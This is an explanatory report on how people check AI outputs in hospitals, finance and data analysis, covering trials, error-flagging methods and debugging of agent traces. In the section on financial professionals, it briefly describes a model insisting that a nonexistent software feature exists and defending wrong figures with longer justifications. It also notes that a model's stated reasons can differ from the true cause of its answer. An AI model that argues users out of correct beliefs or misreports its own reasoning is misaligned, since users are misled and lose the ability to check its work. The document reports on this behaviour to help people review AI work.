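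Wang's financial test left many more errors in the unreviewed answers. Reviewing the 20% of answers selected by the probe caught 45% of Qwen3-8B's errors. Selecting answers by asking the model whether each was true caught 37%, and random selection would catch 20%. Since 30% of the model's answers were wrong, 1,000 answers would contain about 300 errors. Using the probe would catch about 135 of them and leave about 165 in the 800 unreviewed answers, an error rate of 21%. A probe trained on one set of financial questions also worked much less well on another, so a firm would have to retrain it for each task.

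The 21% figure does not apply to current products, because larger models make fewer errors. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on coding and other multi-step tasks. It estimated confidence from how the model had done on earlier tasks. The fifth of results with the lowest confidence contained half of all errors, compared with 45% when the models stated their own confidence. The difference was greater among the tenth of results with the highest confidence, which were 98% accurate with the new method, 90% with stated confidence and 87% with agreement between ten runs.

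An output scored as 98% likely to be correct may still need review. Suppose 2% of such outputs are wrong, each uncaught error costs £500, and a £2 review catches 80% of errors. Each review then prevents an average loss of £8. Skipping it would make financial sense only if an error cost less than £125. An error in a medicine dose or a published figure can cost more than that, so for these outputs the scores are better for deciding what to check first than what to leave unchecked.

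### Random checks of outputs without a flag

Flags can also change how people read the output that isn't flagged. *EndoExtract* (2026) describes a tool that extracts data from ultrasound reports and highlights evidence for review. In workshops, a main concern was that the tool could falsely reassure users, who might then skim important fields and miss errors.

Skimming the unflagged text could cancel out the benefit of the flags. Suppose a doctor reading without flags finds 12 of the 20 errors in a set of summaries. With a checker that flags 10 of the errors, she confirms nine of those. If she skims the rest and finds only two of the other 10, her total falls to 11.

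The small clinician study of *CARE* did not show this effect. Its three clinicians corrected 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones. They did not neglect the unflagged text, but the flags did not clearly help them correct these errors.

One option is to have people review a random sample of unflagged outputs along with the flagged ones. If reviewers don't know which items are random, they have less reason to assume that an item is wrong or safe. Random checks also help estimate the error rate in outputs that nobody would otherwise examine, and can reveal that a new patient group or accounting change has made the threshold for flagging unreliable. But checking 5% of unflagged outputs will catch at most about 5% of the errors in them. Even if 100 random checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

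In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) have a person review every output below a confidence threshold and a random share of those above it. The software adjusts the threshold each time the person finds an error. Suppose the random share is 5% and a hospital wants no more than 10% of errors to escape review. Each error found by a random check represents about 20 errors above the threshold, so the software raises the threshold sharply. When the person finds an error below the threshold, the software lowers it slightly. With these settings, the upward step is 170 times as large as the downward one.

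Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that go unreviewed approaches the target as errors accumulate. The proof holds even when new cases differ from old ones and the confidence score is poor. A poor score leads to more review instead of more missed errors.

But the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If each downward step is 0.001 on a 0-to-1 confidence scale, the guaranteed margin around the 10% target is 10 percentage points after 1,200 errors and 1 point after 12,000. A tool that rarely makes errors may never make that many. For such tools, another version limits escaped errors as a share of all outputs, and its margin shrinks as the number of outputs grows.

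The method performed well in tests on screening harmful responses, coding interviews and labelling data, although the rate of missed errors sometimes slightly exceeded the target. None of the tests used patient records or company filings. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right. If 10% of the tool's errors are never sent for review and reviewers miss 20% of the rest, 28% of the errors will remain.

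## What people catch when they review

Reviewers miss some kinds of error much more often than others. In one hospital trial, clinicians removed about 80% of the unsupported statements a model had added, but corrected only about a quarter of the abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint released in October 2026, describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department to two groups. Clinicians assembled discharge documents from standard templates for one group and edited drafts by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI-drafted documents.

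| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Fixed by clinicians | Left in the final documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

With so few errors, the true rates could plausibly be from 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. The two ranges don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the ranges assume that the errors are independent. If one ambiguous abbreviation accounted for many of the 22 wrong expansions, we can learn less from the trial about abbreviations in general.

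A likely reason for the gap is that an unsupported addition, such as a symptom nobody mentioned, stands out to the clinician, while a wrong expansion puts a familiar medical phrase where the reader expects one. The African tool's misreading of "FGC" was odd enough to notice, but most wrong expansions are probably less strange. To catch them, the clinician has to remember the original abbreviation or go back to the note.

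The errors that remained seem to have been mostly minor. None of the 117 final records intended for other doctors contained a discrepancy rated as seriously consequential. Families also understood the documents about equally well in both groups, which was the trial's main question. But 58 AI-drafted records are too few to rule out a serious discrepancy rate of up to about 5%, and the trial covered only one department.

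### Why the number of edits does not measure safety

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%), but 20 of the 44 errors in the table still reached the final documents. A hospital that tracked only the edit rate could therefore overestimate how carefully its staff were reviewing.

The size of the edits is no better as a guide. Suppose a 2,000-character summary for the woman with kidney disease gives her ramipril dose as 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg. Her doctor can correct it by deleting two characters, or 0.1% of the text. A doctor who rewrites three paragraphs in his own style but overlooks the dose edits far more and leaves the dangerous error in place. Few edits can mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it properly.

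A study at NYU Langone Health in New York found that the documents that received fewer edits also had more errors left in them. For 100 hospital stays of four to eight days, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, compared the treating physicians' account of the stay with one drafted by a tool in Epic's health record, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) read each patient's record for 10 minutes and then had three minutes to improve each account, without knowing who or what had written it.

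The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI accounts and 44.8% in the physicians' accounts. Most of the difference came from additions. On average, residents added 197 characters to an AI account and 359 to a physician's, but they removed similar amounts, 396 and 422. The AI accounts seem to have needed less editing mainly because they left less out.

Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, again without knowing which was which. They rated the AI versions as more complete, but also as having more "confabulations", the study's term for hallucinations and other erroneous entries. In 200 comparisons, they judged the physician's version to have fewer confabulations 52 times and the AI version to have fewer 19 times, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 differences were slight, and overall quality was similar.

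The senior physicians attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The models could not process a whole hospital stay at once, so the tool summarised its own summaries, which often scrambled the sequence. Small and colleagues note that newer models don't need this workaround. Current tools should therefore make fewer errors of this kind, but a low edit count would not prove that they do.

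Looking at what clinicians change is more informative than counting the changes. Guo, Hu and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026). The drafts came from tools that listen to consultations. The researchers divided the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more sentences, and labelled the content involved. An edit could have several labels.

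| What the edit involved | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Some of these changes could affect treatment. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy medicine with 500 mg. After a negative blood test, another changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, to a suspected drug reaction. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to". Many edits only added detail for a specialist or turned conversational phrases into standard medical language.

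The study cannot show how many errors the clinicians missed. The researchers chose only edited notes, had no recordings of the consultations, and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. For example, abbreviations made up only 4.5% of edits, but this may be because the tools handled them well or because clinicians overlooked the mistakes.

Approval rates have a similar weakness. In the London study, doctors approved 92% of the AI summaries with no more than minor changes, according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. But they also gave 26% of the AI summaries a score of three or higher for potential harm. They declined to approve only 8%, so they must have approved at least 18% despite such a score. Their minor changes may have fixed some of these problems, but a hospital can't tell from the approval rate.

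### Automation bias and other reasons for missed errors

In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, William Small, who led the NYU study, links its results to automation bias. He warns that AI can convince clinicians its text is correct, and that busy people are especially likely to copy it without thinking about the consequences of an error.

Reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias (undue trust in a machine's output), but also because they are short of time, lack the relevant knowledge or can't see the source. To isolate automation bias, a study therefore has to compare how often people miss the same errors with and without the machine's influence. For example, it could give two groups the same flawed summary and tell only one group that an AI wrote it.

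The NYU study was not designed to isolate the effect of fluent text. The residents did not know which accounts came from the AI, so they could not have trusted them for that reason unless they recognised the style. The senior physicians rated only the edited versions, so the AI accounts may have contained more errors before editing. Small and colleagues call the result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. Fluent text could well have that effect, but these results don't separate it from the effect of more errors in the original drafts.

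*Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), a commentary on the study, suggests that the residents may have missed subtle errors because they had only 10 minutes to review the record of a patient they had never met. A doctor who had treated the patient all week might notice that two events were in the wrong order. The commentary also raises the concern that clinicians who use such tools for years may start to copy the tools' habits and errors.

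If a hospital's reviewers miss errors because they trust the tool too much, warnings may help. If they miss errors because they have three minutes to check a long record, they need more time or a faster way to reach the source.

### When review made the documents better

The clearest example of successful review is a randomised pilot at Kyoto University Hospital, reported in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (2026). Takayama, Sado and colleagues asked 17 eye doctors to prepare a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated patients. Eight doctors edited drafts that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, had produced by filling in templates. The other nine wrote the documents themselves from similar templates. Specialists then scored every document from 0 to 10 without knowing how it was produced.

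| Average score | Unedited AI draft | Doctor alone | AI draft edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The drafts were worse than what doctors wrote on their own, but they scored better once doctors had revised them. The advantage was statistically significant for referral letters but not for summaries. Only one specialist scored each case, and the scores measure overall quality, so the trial does not show what share of the errors the doctors caught. The simulated records were also tidier than most real ones, which probably made checking easier.

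Review did not clearly save time. Editing a summary took about a minute less than writing one, and editing a referral letter took almost a minute longer than writing one, but neither difference was statistically significant. Takayama and colleagues think the rigid templates suited summaries better than letters, which doctors prefer to write in their own way.

How much time a tool can save depends on how much of the record the doctor still has to read. Writing a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. Editing a draft for three minutes instead, as in the NYU study, would save most of that time. But if the doctor also spends 10 minutes reading the record, as the residents did, the total is 13 minutes, close to the lower end of that range.

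Editing can also remove useful information. In the South Korean study *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians wrote their own notes for 50 cases, then edited AI drafts for the same cases. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the edited drafts scored 4.38 for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.20 for the physicians' own notes. For completeness, the edited drafts scored 4.23, above the physicians' own notes at 4.03 but below the unedited drafts at 4.34. The physicians had evidently cut some details that the graders valued. Their familiarity with the cases by the time they edited the drafts may also explain part of the improvement over their own notes.

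### People who check data analyses

A doctor who edits a summary usually knows what a good one looks like, but a business user who asks an AI to analyse sales data may not know enough about the method to judge it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave eight AI analyses of data from a fictional television company to ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science. The participants saw a plain-language explanation of the method and results, which the researchers had checked against the code.

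The researchers tried hard to make participants sceptical. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate its method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee. Even so, participants did not consistently find any of the faults, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

Spotting many of these faults did not require technical knowledge. In one task, the AI was supposed to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Another analysis ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales, and most of the participants missed this, although they worked in marketing and sales. They were better at spotting faulty logic than omissions, which the LLM judges also struggled to detect.

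Virk and Liu conclude that people struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. Some also showed little interest in the method and wanted charts and recommendations instead. Automation bias is not a convincing explanation here, given the warnings and the bonus.

In a second survey, 18 people reviewed new analyses that the researchers had laid out as separate steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternative methods. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the problem with the price range, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. But on four other tasks, people found the most faults when they saw the alternatives. The groups were so small that chance could explain even the difference between eight and four. Separating the steps still takes little effort and may help people notice simple mistakes, while technical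 alternatives can distract from them.

People who work with data regularly have their own ways of checking. Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Analysis*, interviewed 18 people who make charts and other data visualisations. Most said they did not fully trust LLMs, but few described thorough checks:

| Check | People who mentioned it | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 | A plausible wrong value |
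| Checking a few data points | 5 | An error in the other points |
| Checking summary statistics, such as the highest and lowest values | 5 | Correct values attached to the wrong years |
| Comparing with the raw data | 3 | A wrong formula or definition |
| Asking the same or another LLM to check or run tests | 3 | An error that both models make |

The last column is based on the kinds of error described earlier. If a tool swaps the manufacturer's margins of 12% for 2024 and 10% for 2025, the highest and lowest values are still correct, but the trend is reversed. Checking a few points is likely to find an error only when errors are common. If 1% of the values in a table are wrong, five random checks have only about a 5% chance of finding one.

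Some of the errors people described were easy to catch, and others were hard. One person asked for a map with certain states shaded, and the model left one out. When asked to add it, the model also shaded the whole Eastern Seaboard, and later some Canadian provinces. The user saw the mistake immediately and eventually made the map by hand. Another person described code that ran without a problem but grouped the data incorrectly, and the results looked fine at first glance. The table counts only what people mentioned in interviews of about half an hour, not how often they did each check or how many errors they found.

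### Financial professionals and models that argue back

Evidence on financial professionals is more indirect. Neither Xue, Zhang and Zhu's study of stock analysts nor the FinGround trial measured what share of errors the analysts caught. A bank therefore cannot assume that its analysts catch 80% of errors, the rate used in the earlier cost example, without testing them.

In conversation, a model can generate a defense of its answer, which adds a difficulty that a written report doesn't have. One person whom Spivak and colleagues interviewed knew that a charting program lacked a certain feature but kept getting replies from the model that it existed. The user called this "arguing with this bot". Someone who knew the program less well might have given in. This single anecdote doesn't show how often professionals back down, but earlier research that Virk and Liu cited found that explanations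 made people rely more on AI recommendations even when the explanations were wrong.

An analyst who doubts the manufacturer's 2025 margin might ask the model, "Are you sure?" The model may repeat a wrong figure with a longer justification or apologise and withdraw a correct one, so its reply is not evidence of what the annual report says. It is safer to ask for the two source cells and the formula, then check them against the report. If the disagreement is about a definition, such as whether to exclude a restructuring charge, the analyst can compare the answer with the company's own definition or ask a colleague who has not read the model's justification.

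### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Training and warnings** are easy to introduce, but these studies suggest they are not enough. The NYU residents had training on a quality standard that required accounts to be free of confabulations, and the business users had repeated warnings, yet both groups left errors in place. Neither study included people without the training or warnings, so these measures may still have helped. Small told Becker's Hospital Review that users need to know which types of errors AI makes. Training about expanded abbreviations, for instance, gives a clinician something specific to look for, unlike a general warning to be careful.

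A **checklist** can turn that advice into a routine. Guo and colleagues recommend that clinicians prioritise names and doses of medicines, details of tests and procedures, patient identifiers, and how certain each diagnosis is. Their study did not test whether this routine catches more errors. The list is also based on what clinicians already change, so it could leave out errors they tend to miss. A hospital can find those errors and add them to the list by comparing a sample of original drafts and final documents with the patient records. Abbreviations would also belong on it, given the paediatric results.

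A **forced first judgement** requires the reviewer to reach a view before seeing the AI's answer. For the woman with kidney disease, the doctor might list her current medicines and latest kidney result before opening the summary. Comparing the two could reveal an omission. The NYU residents did something similar when they read the record before editing, and errors still remained. The study had no group that edited without reading first, so it doesn't show how much the reading helped. This approach gives up much of the time the AI saves, so it makes most sense for a few important facts.

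**Highlighting and source links** have been tested more directly, with mixed results. In the studies described earlier, people heeded warnings in red, but CARE's flags did not clearly help clinicians correct errors, and SymGen's links made checking faster but no more accurate. After their study, NYU Langone and Epic added links from each fact in a draft to the original note. These should make checking easier, but the published results do not cover them. Becker's Hospital Review reports that NYU Langone's next step is a randomised trial of how the tool affects the quality of notes and the time clinicians spend on them.

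**Planted errors** can be used to measure how well people review. Suppose a hospital plants 40 errors in test summaries and its doctors catch 30, a recall of 75%. If they also find 60 real errors in the same summaries, there were probably about 80 real errors in total, and the doctors missed about 20. With only 40 planted errors, the true recall could plausibly be between 60% and 86%, so the doctors could have missed anywhere from about 10 to 40 real errors.

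The planted errors need to resemble the real ones. In the paediatric trial, clinicians caught 82% of unsupported additions but only 55% of the two kinds of error combined, so a test that used only unsupported additions would have overestimated recall. The hospital should also run such tests on copies, so that no planted error can reach a patient's record. This calculation can't show whether regular tests keep reviewers more alert.

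A second reader can catch some of what the first one misses. If two clinicians each caught 27% of wrong abbreviation expansions and their misses were independent, together they would catch 47%. Under the same assumption, two who each caught 82% of unsupported additions would together catch 97%. The real gains would probably be smaller, because an error that looks plausible to one clinician is likely to look plausible to another.

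The NYU study gives some support for a second reading, because the senior physicians noticed confabulations that the residents had left in. When two senior physicians rated the same pair of accounts, they gave the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging. Some of that disagreement may reflect different standards, but it also suggests that two people can notice different things. Because a second reading can double the work of review, a hospital might reserve it for medicine changes and other details where an error could do serious harm. The second reader should check those details against the record before seeing the first reader's corrections.

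## Finding and repairing the step that failed

Debugging an analysis tool requires a trace, a stored record of the steps, inputs, tool calls and intermediate results that produced an output.

Suppose the 71-year-old woman with kidney disease is back in hospital. On 9 October 2025, the tool summarises her record and gives her current potassium as 4.2 mmol/L, which is normal. That result dates from 9 May, during an earlier admission. Her latest result, from 8 October, is 5.7, which is high. The mistake could harm her because she takes ramipril, which can raise potassium further. A source link would open a real laboratory entry with the right patient, test and unit, so only the date would reveal the error.

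### What a trace must contain

An investigator who wants to know how 4.2 got into the summary has to reconstruct the run. Each part of the trace answers a different question:

| Part of the trace | Question it answers in this case |
|---|---|
| User's question and settings | Did the doctor ask about this admission or the whole year? |
| Data and document versions | Was the October result already in the record when the tool ran? |
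| Retrieved passages | Did the model receive that result? |
| Instructions to the model | Did they define "current"? |
| Model version and settings | Can the investigator run the same model again? |
| Code and tool calls | How did the software read and sort the dates? |
| Intermediate tables | Which date did the software attach to each value? |
| Edits | Did the model write 4.2, or did a clinician type it in? |

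Finding the step that failed requires a log of the model's inputs as well as its outputs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes TraceElephant, a collection of failed runs that includes the model's input at every step. Without the inputs, an investigator cannot tell whether the model overlooked the October result or never received it. The log should also identify the version of the patient's record that the model used, because the record changes daily and a rerun a week later may retrieve different notes. A full log contains patient data, so it needs the same protection as the record.

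Asking the model why it reported 4.2 is not a reliable way to find the fault. It might reply that it used the most recent result, but that reply is newly generated text, not a record of what happened. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the reasons a model states often differ from the true cause of its answer. Even an accurate reply could hide the fault. If the software had put the wrong dates on the results, 4.2 would have been the most recent value by the dates the model received. The reasoning text that many tools log can likewise suggest where to look, but the investigator still has to check the data.

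### Tracing the wrong potassium value

The investigation has six steps:

1. **Reproduce the error.** Run the tool several times with the same question, data, instructions and model version, and count how often it reports 4.2.
2. **Find the first wrong intermediate result.** Compare each stage with the patient's record, starting from the beginning.
3. **Replace one component at a time.** Give the next stage an input that is known to be correct, and leave everything else unchanged.
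4. **Rerun** the later stages and see whether the error disappears.
5. **Correct** the component whose replacement removed the error.
6. **Add the case to a test set**, with the right answer, and run it again after every later change.

At least three faults could produce the same wrong sentence. The search might miss the October result. The software might read dates as month first, although this hospital writes the day first. It would then read 08/10/2025 as 10 August and 09/05/2025 as 5 September, so the May result would look newer. Or the model might receive a correct table and still write the wrong value.

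| Stage | Correct run | Retrieval fault | Date fault | Writing fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results found | 4.2 and 5.7 | **4.2 only** | 4.2 and 5.7 | 4.2 and 5.7 |
| Dates attached | 9 May: 4.2; 8 October: 5.7 | 9 May: 4.2 | **5 September: 4.2; 10 August: 5.7** | 9 May: 4.2; 8 October: 5.7 |
| Latest value | 5.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Summary | 5.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 | **4.2** |

The investigator starts with the first wrong entry in each column, shown in bold. To confirm it, the investigator supplies both laboratory entries by hand in place of the search results. If the summary changes to 5.7, retrieval was at fault. If it doesn't, the investigator supplies a table with the correct dates. If the error remains, the model had the right data and wrote the wrong value. The order matters because a complete table with correct dates would also hide a retrieval fault. Fin-RATE applied the same principle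 to thousands of questions by comparing supplied and retrieved passages.

The position paper *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for a similar standard in research. Anyone who claims that an AI agent failed because of something earlier in its run should restore the same state, change only that thing, and let the agent continue. The paper criticises studies in which a person or a model assigns causes by reading finished runs, without rerunning anything.

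Rerunning can also miss the faulty step. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults in systems that search several times before answering. An error in the first search sometimes showed up only in the final answer, and sometimes a later search repaired it. In 51 failures caused by a corrupted second search, repairing one search at a time identified the corrupted search 59% of the time. A model that only read the trace identified it 49% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

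The first wrong result is also not always the best place to make a repair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest point where a run went wrong from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. In the potassium case, the ambiguous date format came from the laboratory system, which the hospital may be unable to change. The tool's developer can still prevent the error by fixing how the tool reads those dates.

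Each of the three faults needs its own repair, and the wrong sentence alone doesn't show which one is needed. Adding the instruction "always use the latest result" would not fix the retrieval or date fault, because 4.2 was already the latest result in the data the model received. The instruction might help with the writing fault, but having ordinary software select the latest value and copy it into the text would be safer.

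*A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of a repair aimed at the wrong cause. A small IBM model was right only about 20% of the time when it turned ordinary requests into GraphQL, a language for querying data. Better instructions raised this to only 27%. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on the test questions, and it scored 96%. That score did not measure how well the model would handle new questions, but it showed that the model could do the task and had seen too few examples. Training on separate examples, mixed with general material, raised accuracy to 60%.

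### MUSE and its user study

Most people who use an analysis tool cannot read code or a raw log. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) built *MUSE* to help these users follow and correct an AI agent that analyses data. MUSE is a second AI program that reads the agent's log while the agent works. The log includes the agent's reasoning text, code, tool calls, error messages and intermediate files. MUSE divides it into stages, such as cleaning the data or building a model, and shows each stage at five levels of detail, from a title to the full code and output.

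A user can drag a step into a chat window and ask what it did or whether its result looks reasonable. MUSE also attaches warnings to suspicious steps and offers possible repairs, which it passes to the agent with the relevant context. To check a result, the user highlights it and selects "Help me verify". MUSE suggests several checks, writes a program for the one the user chooses, and runs it separately without changing the analysis.

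In the paper's example, a sales manager asks for a demand forecast. He sees a warning that the agent deleted every row with a missing value, including early sales records that might be useful, and he chooses to keep them. Later he has MUSE recompute the forecast's accuracy score, which is correct. Because this check only repeats the calculation, it would have passed even if the agent had wrongly deleted the rows.

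Chen and colleagues tested MUSE with 15 people, nine of whom had little technical background. Each person did two prediction tasks, such as forecasting delivery times, with one of three displays. One group saw raw logs, one used MUSE, and one used a display based on DiLLS, an earlier research tool that summarises an agent's actions in layers. The DiLLS-based display had the same kind of warnings as MUSE but no built-in way to act on them.

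| | Raw logs | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average number of warnings fixed | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Average confidence in the result | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

A readable account of the run seems to have helped a lot, since both groups that had one nearly always succeeded. MUSE's extra functions led people to fix more warnings, but these people did not get more correct results than those using DiLLS, and the two-minute difference in time was not statistically significant. However, nine of ten tasks were already correct, which left little room for improvement.

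People who used DiLLS were right as often as people who used MUSE but rated their confidence much lower. Those with raw logs failed half of their tasks and still rated their confidence higher than the DiLLS group did. With five people in each group, chance could explain some of these differences, but a display that raises confidence more than accuracy could make automation bias worse.

Participants also left many problems unaddressed. They used the verification function only five times in ten tasks. Across the study, 56% of warnings concerned unchecked assumptions about the data's structure, such as what a column contains. Participants requested seven revisions in response to warnings about method, but only two in response to warnings about the meaning or structure of the data. A warning about a misread date column would be of the second kind. A clinician who knows the patient might respond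 better to such a warning, but the study did not include patient records or company accounts.

### What developers have that users lack

Developers can look for patterns across many outputs. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool for doing this. A model scores each answer in a dataset and writes a critique of it. The software then groups similar critiques into recurring problems and counts them, and a developer can click on a problem to see the answers behind it. In a test on an older model's answers to technical support questions, the tool reported missing details or steps in 36% and inaccurate or irrelevant information in 9%.

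CLEAR and MUSE suit different stages of the work. CLEAR could reveal that a hospital's tool often reports outdated results, which a doctor reading one summary could not know. But CLEAR examines finished answers, so the developer would still need traces to learn whether retrieval, date reading or writing caused the error. Its counts also depend on the judge's accuracy. In one study, 12 AI practitioners and researchers rated CLEAR 4.25 for saving time but 3.83 for trustworthiness. Some found its descriptions vague or could not tell which problems were most serious.

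To run CLEAR, a developer needs the Python programming language, a configuration file, a judge model and a set of outputs. The doctor who notices the wrong potassium value usually lacks several things:

- **Access.** She sees the summary and perhaps its source links, but not the search results, instructions or code.
- **Vocabulary.** One person in the MUSE study found even the lower levels of DiLLS's summaries "too cryptic". A doctor can recognise that a result is five months old without knowing what a date parser is.
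- **Time.** Even with the best display, people in the MUSE study spent 17 minutes on each task, far longer than a clinician usually has for a chart.
- **Permission.** Even if she identifies the fault, she cannot change a supplier's software, and a change to a shared instruction would affect every other user.

She knows the right answer and where it appears in the record, which the developer does not. With that information and the trace, the developer can reproduce the error without asking her to diagnose the software.

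### Can AI find the faulty step automatically?

If a model could read a trace and identify the faulty step, developers would have less to search. Researchers test this on failed runs of AI agents in which the faulty step is already known, either from human review or from the experiment's design. The model usually has to find the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

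Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In one run, the agents had to count the films that were in the top ten of two different rankings. One agent retrieved a table that listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but another left the film out of its comparison and counted five shared films instead of six. The search had found the right data, so the comparison was the step that caused the failure.

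*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score on Who&When among these studies. Its method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It found the exact step that failed in 52.7% of runs, compared with 17.9% when the same model read the whole run and answered at once. It came within three steps in 71.7% of runs.

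Scores on other benchmarks vary widely:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 9 in one group, 52 in the other | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant | 218 | 27 | 27.1% (Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*) |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 156 | 23.6% (Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*) |
| Who&When Pro, text only | 6,257 | About 6 | 90.9% (Duan and colleagues) |

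The failed step is harder to find in long runs, partly because there are more steps to choose from. People find it harder too. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for software tasks averaging 120 steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A newer model does not necessarily solve the problem. Luo and colleagues' method scored 46.2% on Who&When with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 46.7% with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

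The 90.9% on Who&When Pro is probably a poor guide to performance on real failures. *Who&When Pro* (2026) creates each failure by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error. This establishes exactly where each run went wrong, but it can also leave clues to the error's location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one group of 311 runs, the agent's reasoning text stopped right after the planted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored almost perfectly, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning text to the later steps. Models without that training lost at most nine points.

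Duan and colleagues' method also learns from labelled failures. Its score fell from 90.9% on planted errors to 27.1% on natural ones, which fits this explanation, although the natural runs were also longer. The method is more useful for making a shortlist. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, it ranked the faulty step first 37.5% of the time and in the top three 77.8% of the time. A developer could then test the top three steps by replacing their inputs.

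The other benchmark from 2025, TRAIL, contains real agent runs in which people marked the errors. Checking these runs piece by piece seems to work much better than reading each one all at once. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the piece-by-piece approach reached location accuracy of 82% on information-retrieval runs and 86% on software runs, compared with at most 55% for models that read the whole run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a separate test, with different scoring, in which the older GPT-4o came within two steps of the faulty step in 18% of runs and never found the exact one.

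Models may also diagnose failures better when they can run tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that investigates failed software tasks by running code and reading error logs. Its best version agreed with people about the type of cause almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.83 compared with 0.93). The benefit depended on the model, and weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task.

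DataTrace is the closest of these tests to financial analysis. In one case, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because the software applied the previous day's exchange rates several steps earlier, and no error message appears. Kwok and colleagues tested seven models twice on each of 64 such data problems. The models found the cause 48% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found it 69% of the time.

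The researchers also recorded which tables and files each model opened. On average, the model had examined less than half of the expected evidence in 18% of correct diagnoses. These cases all had an explicit error message, which could have revealed the cause. When the only symptom was a wrong number, the model had examined enough evidence to support every correct diagnosis. Models sometimes overlooked obvious sources of help. For example, GPT-5 once identified the wrong table as the cause without opening an incident report that described the problem.

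### Why a repair may not last

Because a model's answers vary between runs, one correct rerun may be luck. If an error occurs in a share *e* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* correct runs in a row without any repair is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Suppose the tool gave the wrong value, 4.2, in four of every ten runs. Ten correct runs in a row after a change would be strong evidence that the change worked, since the chance of getting them without a repair is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. If the error had occurred in only one run in ten, that chance would be 35%, and the developer would need 29 correct runs in a row to bring it below 5%. The date fault is easier to test because the software misreads the same date the same way every time.

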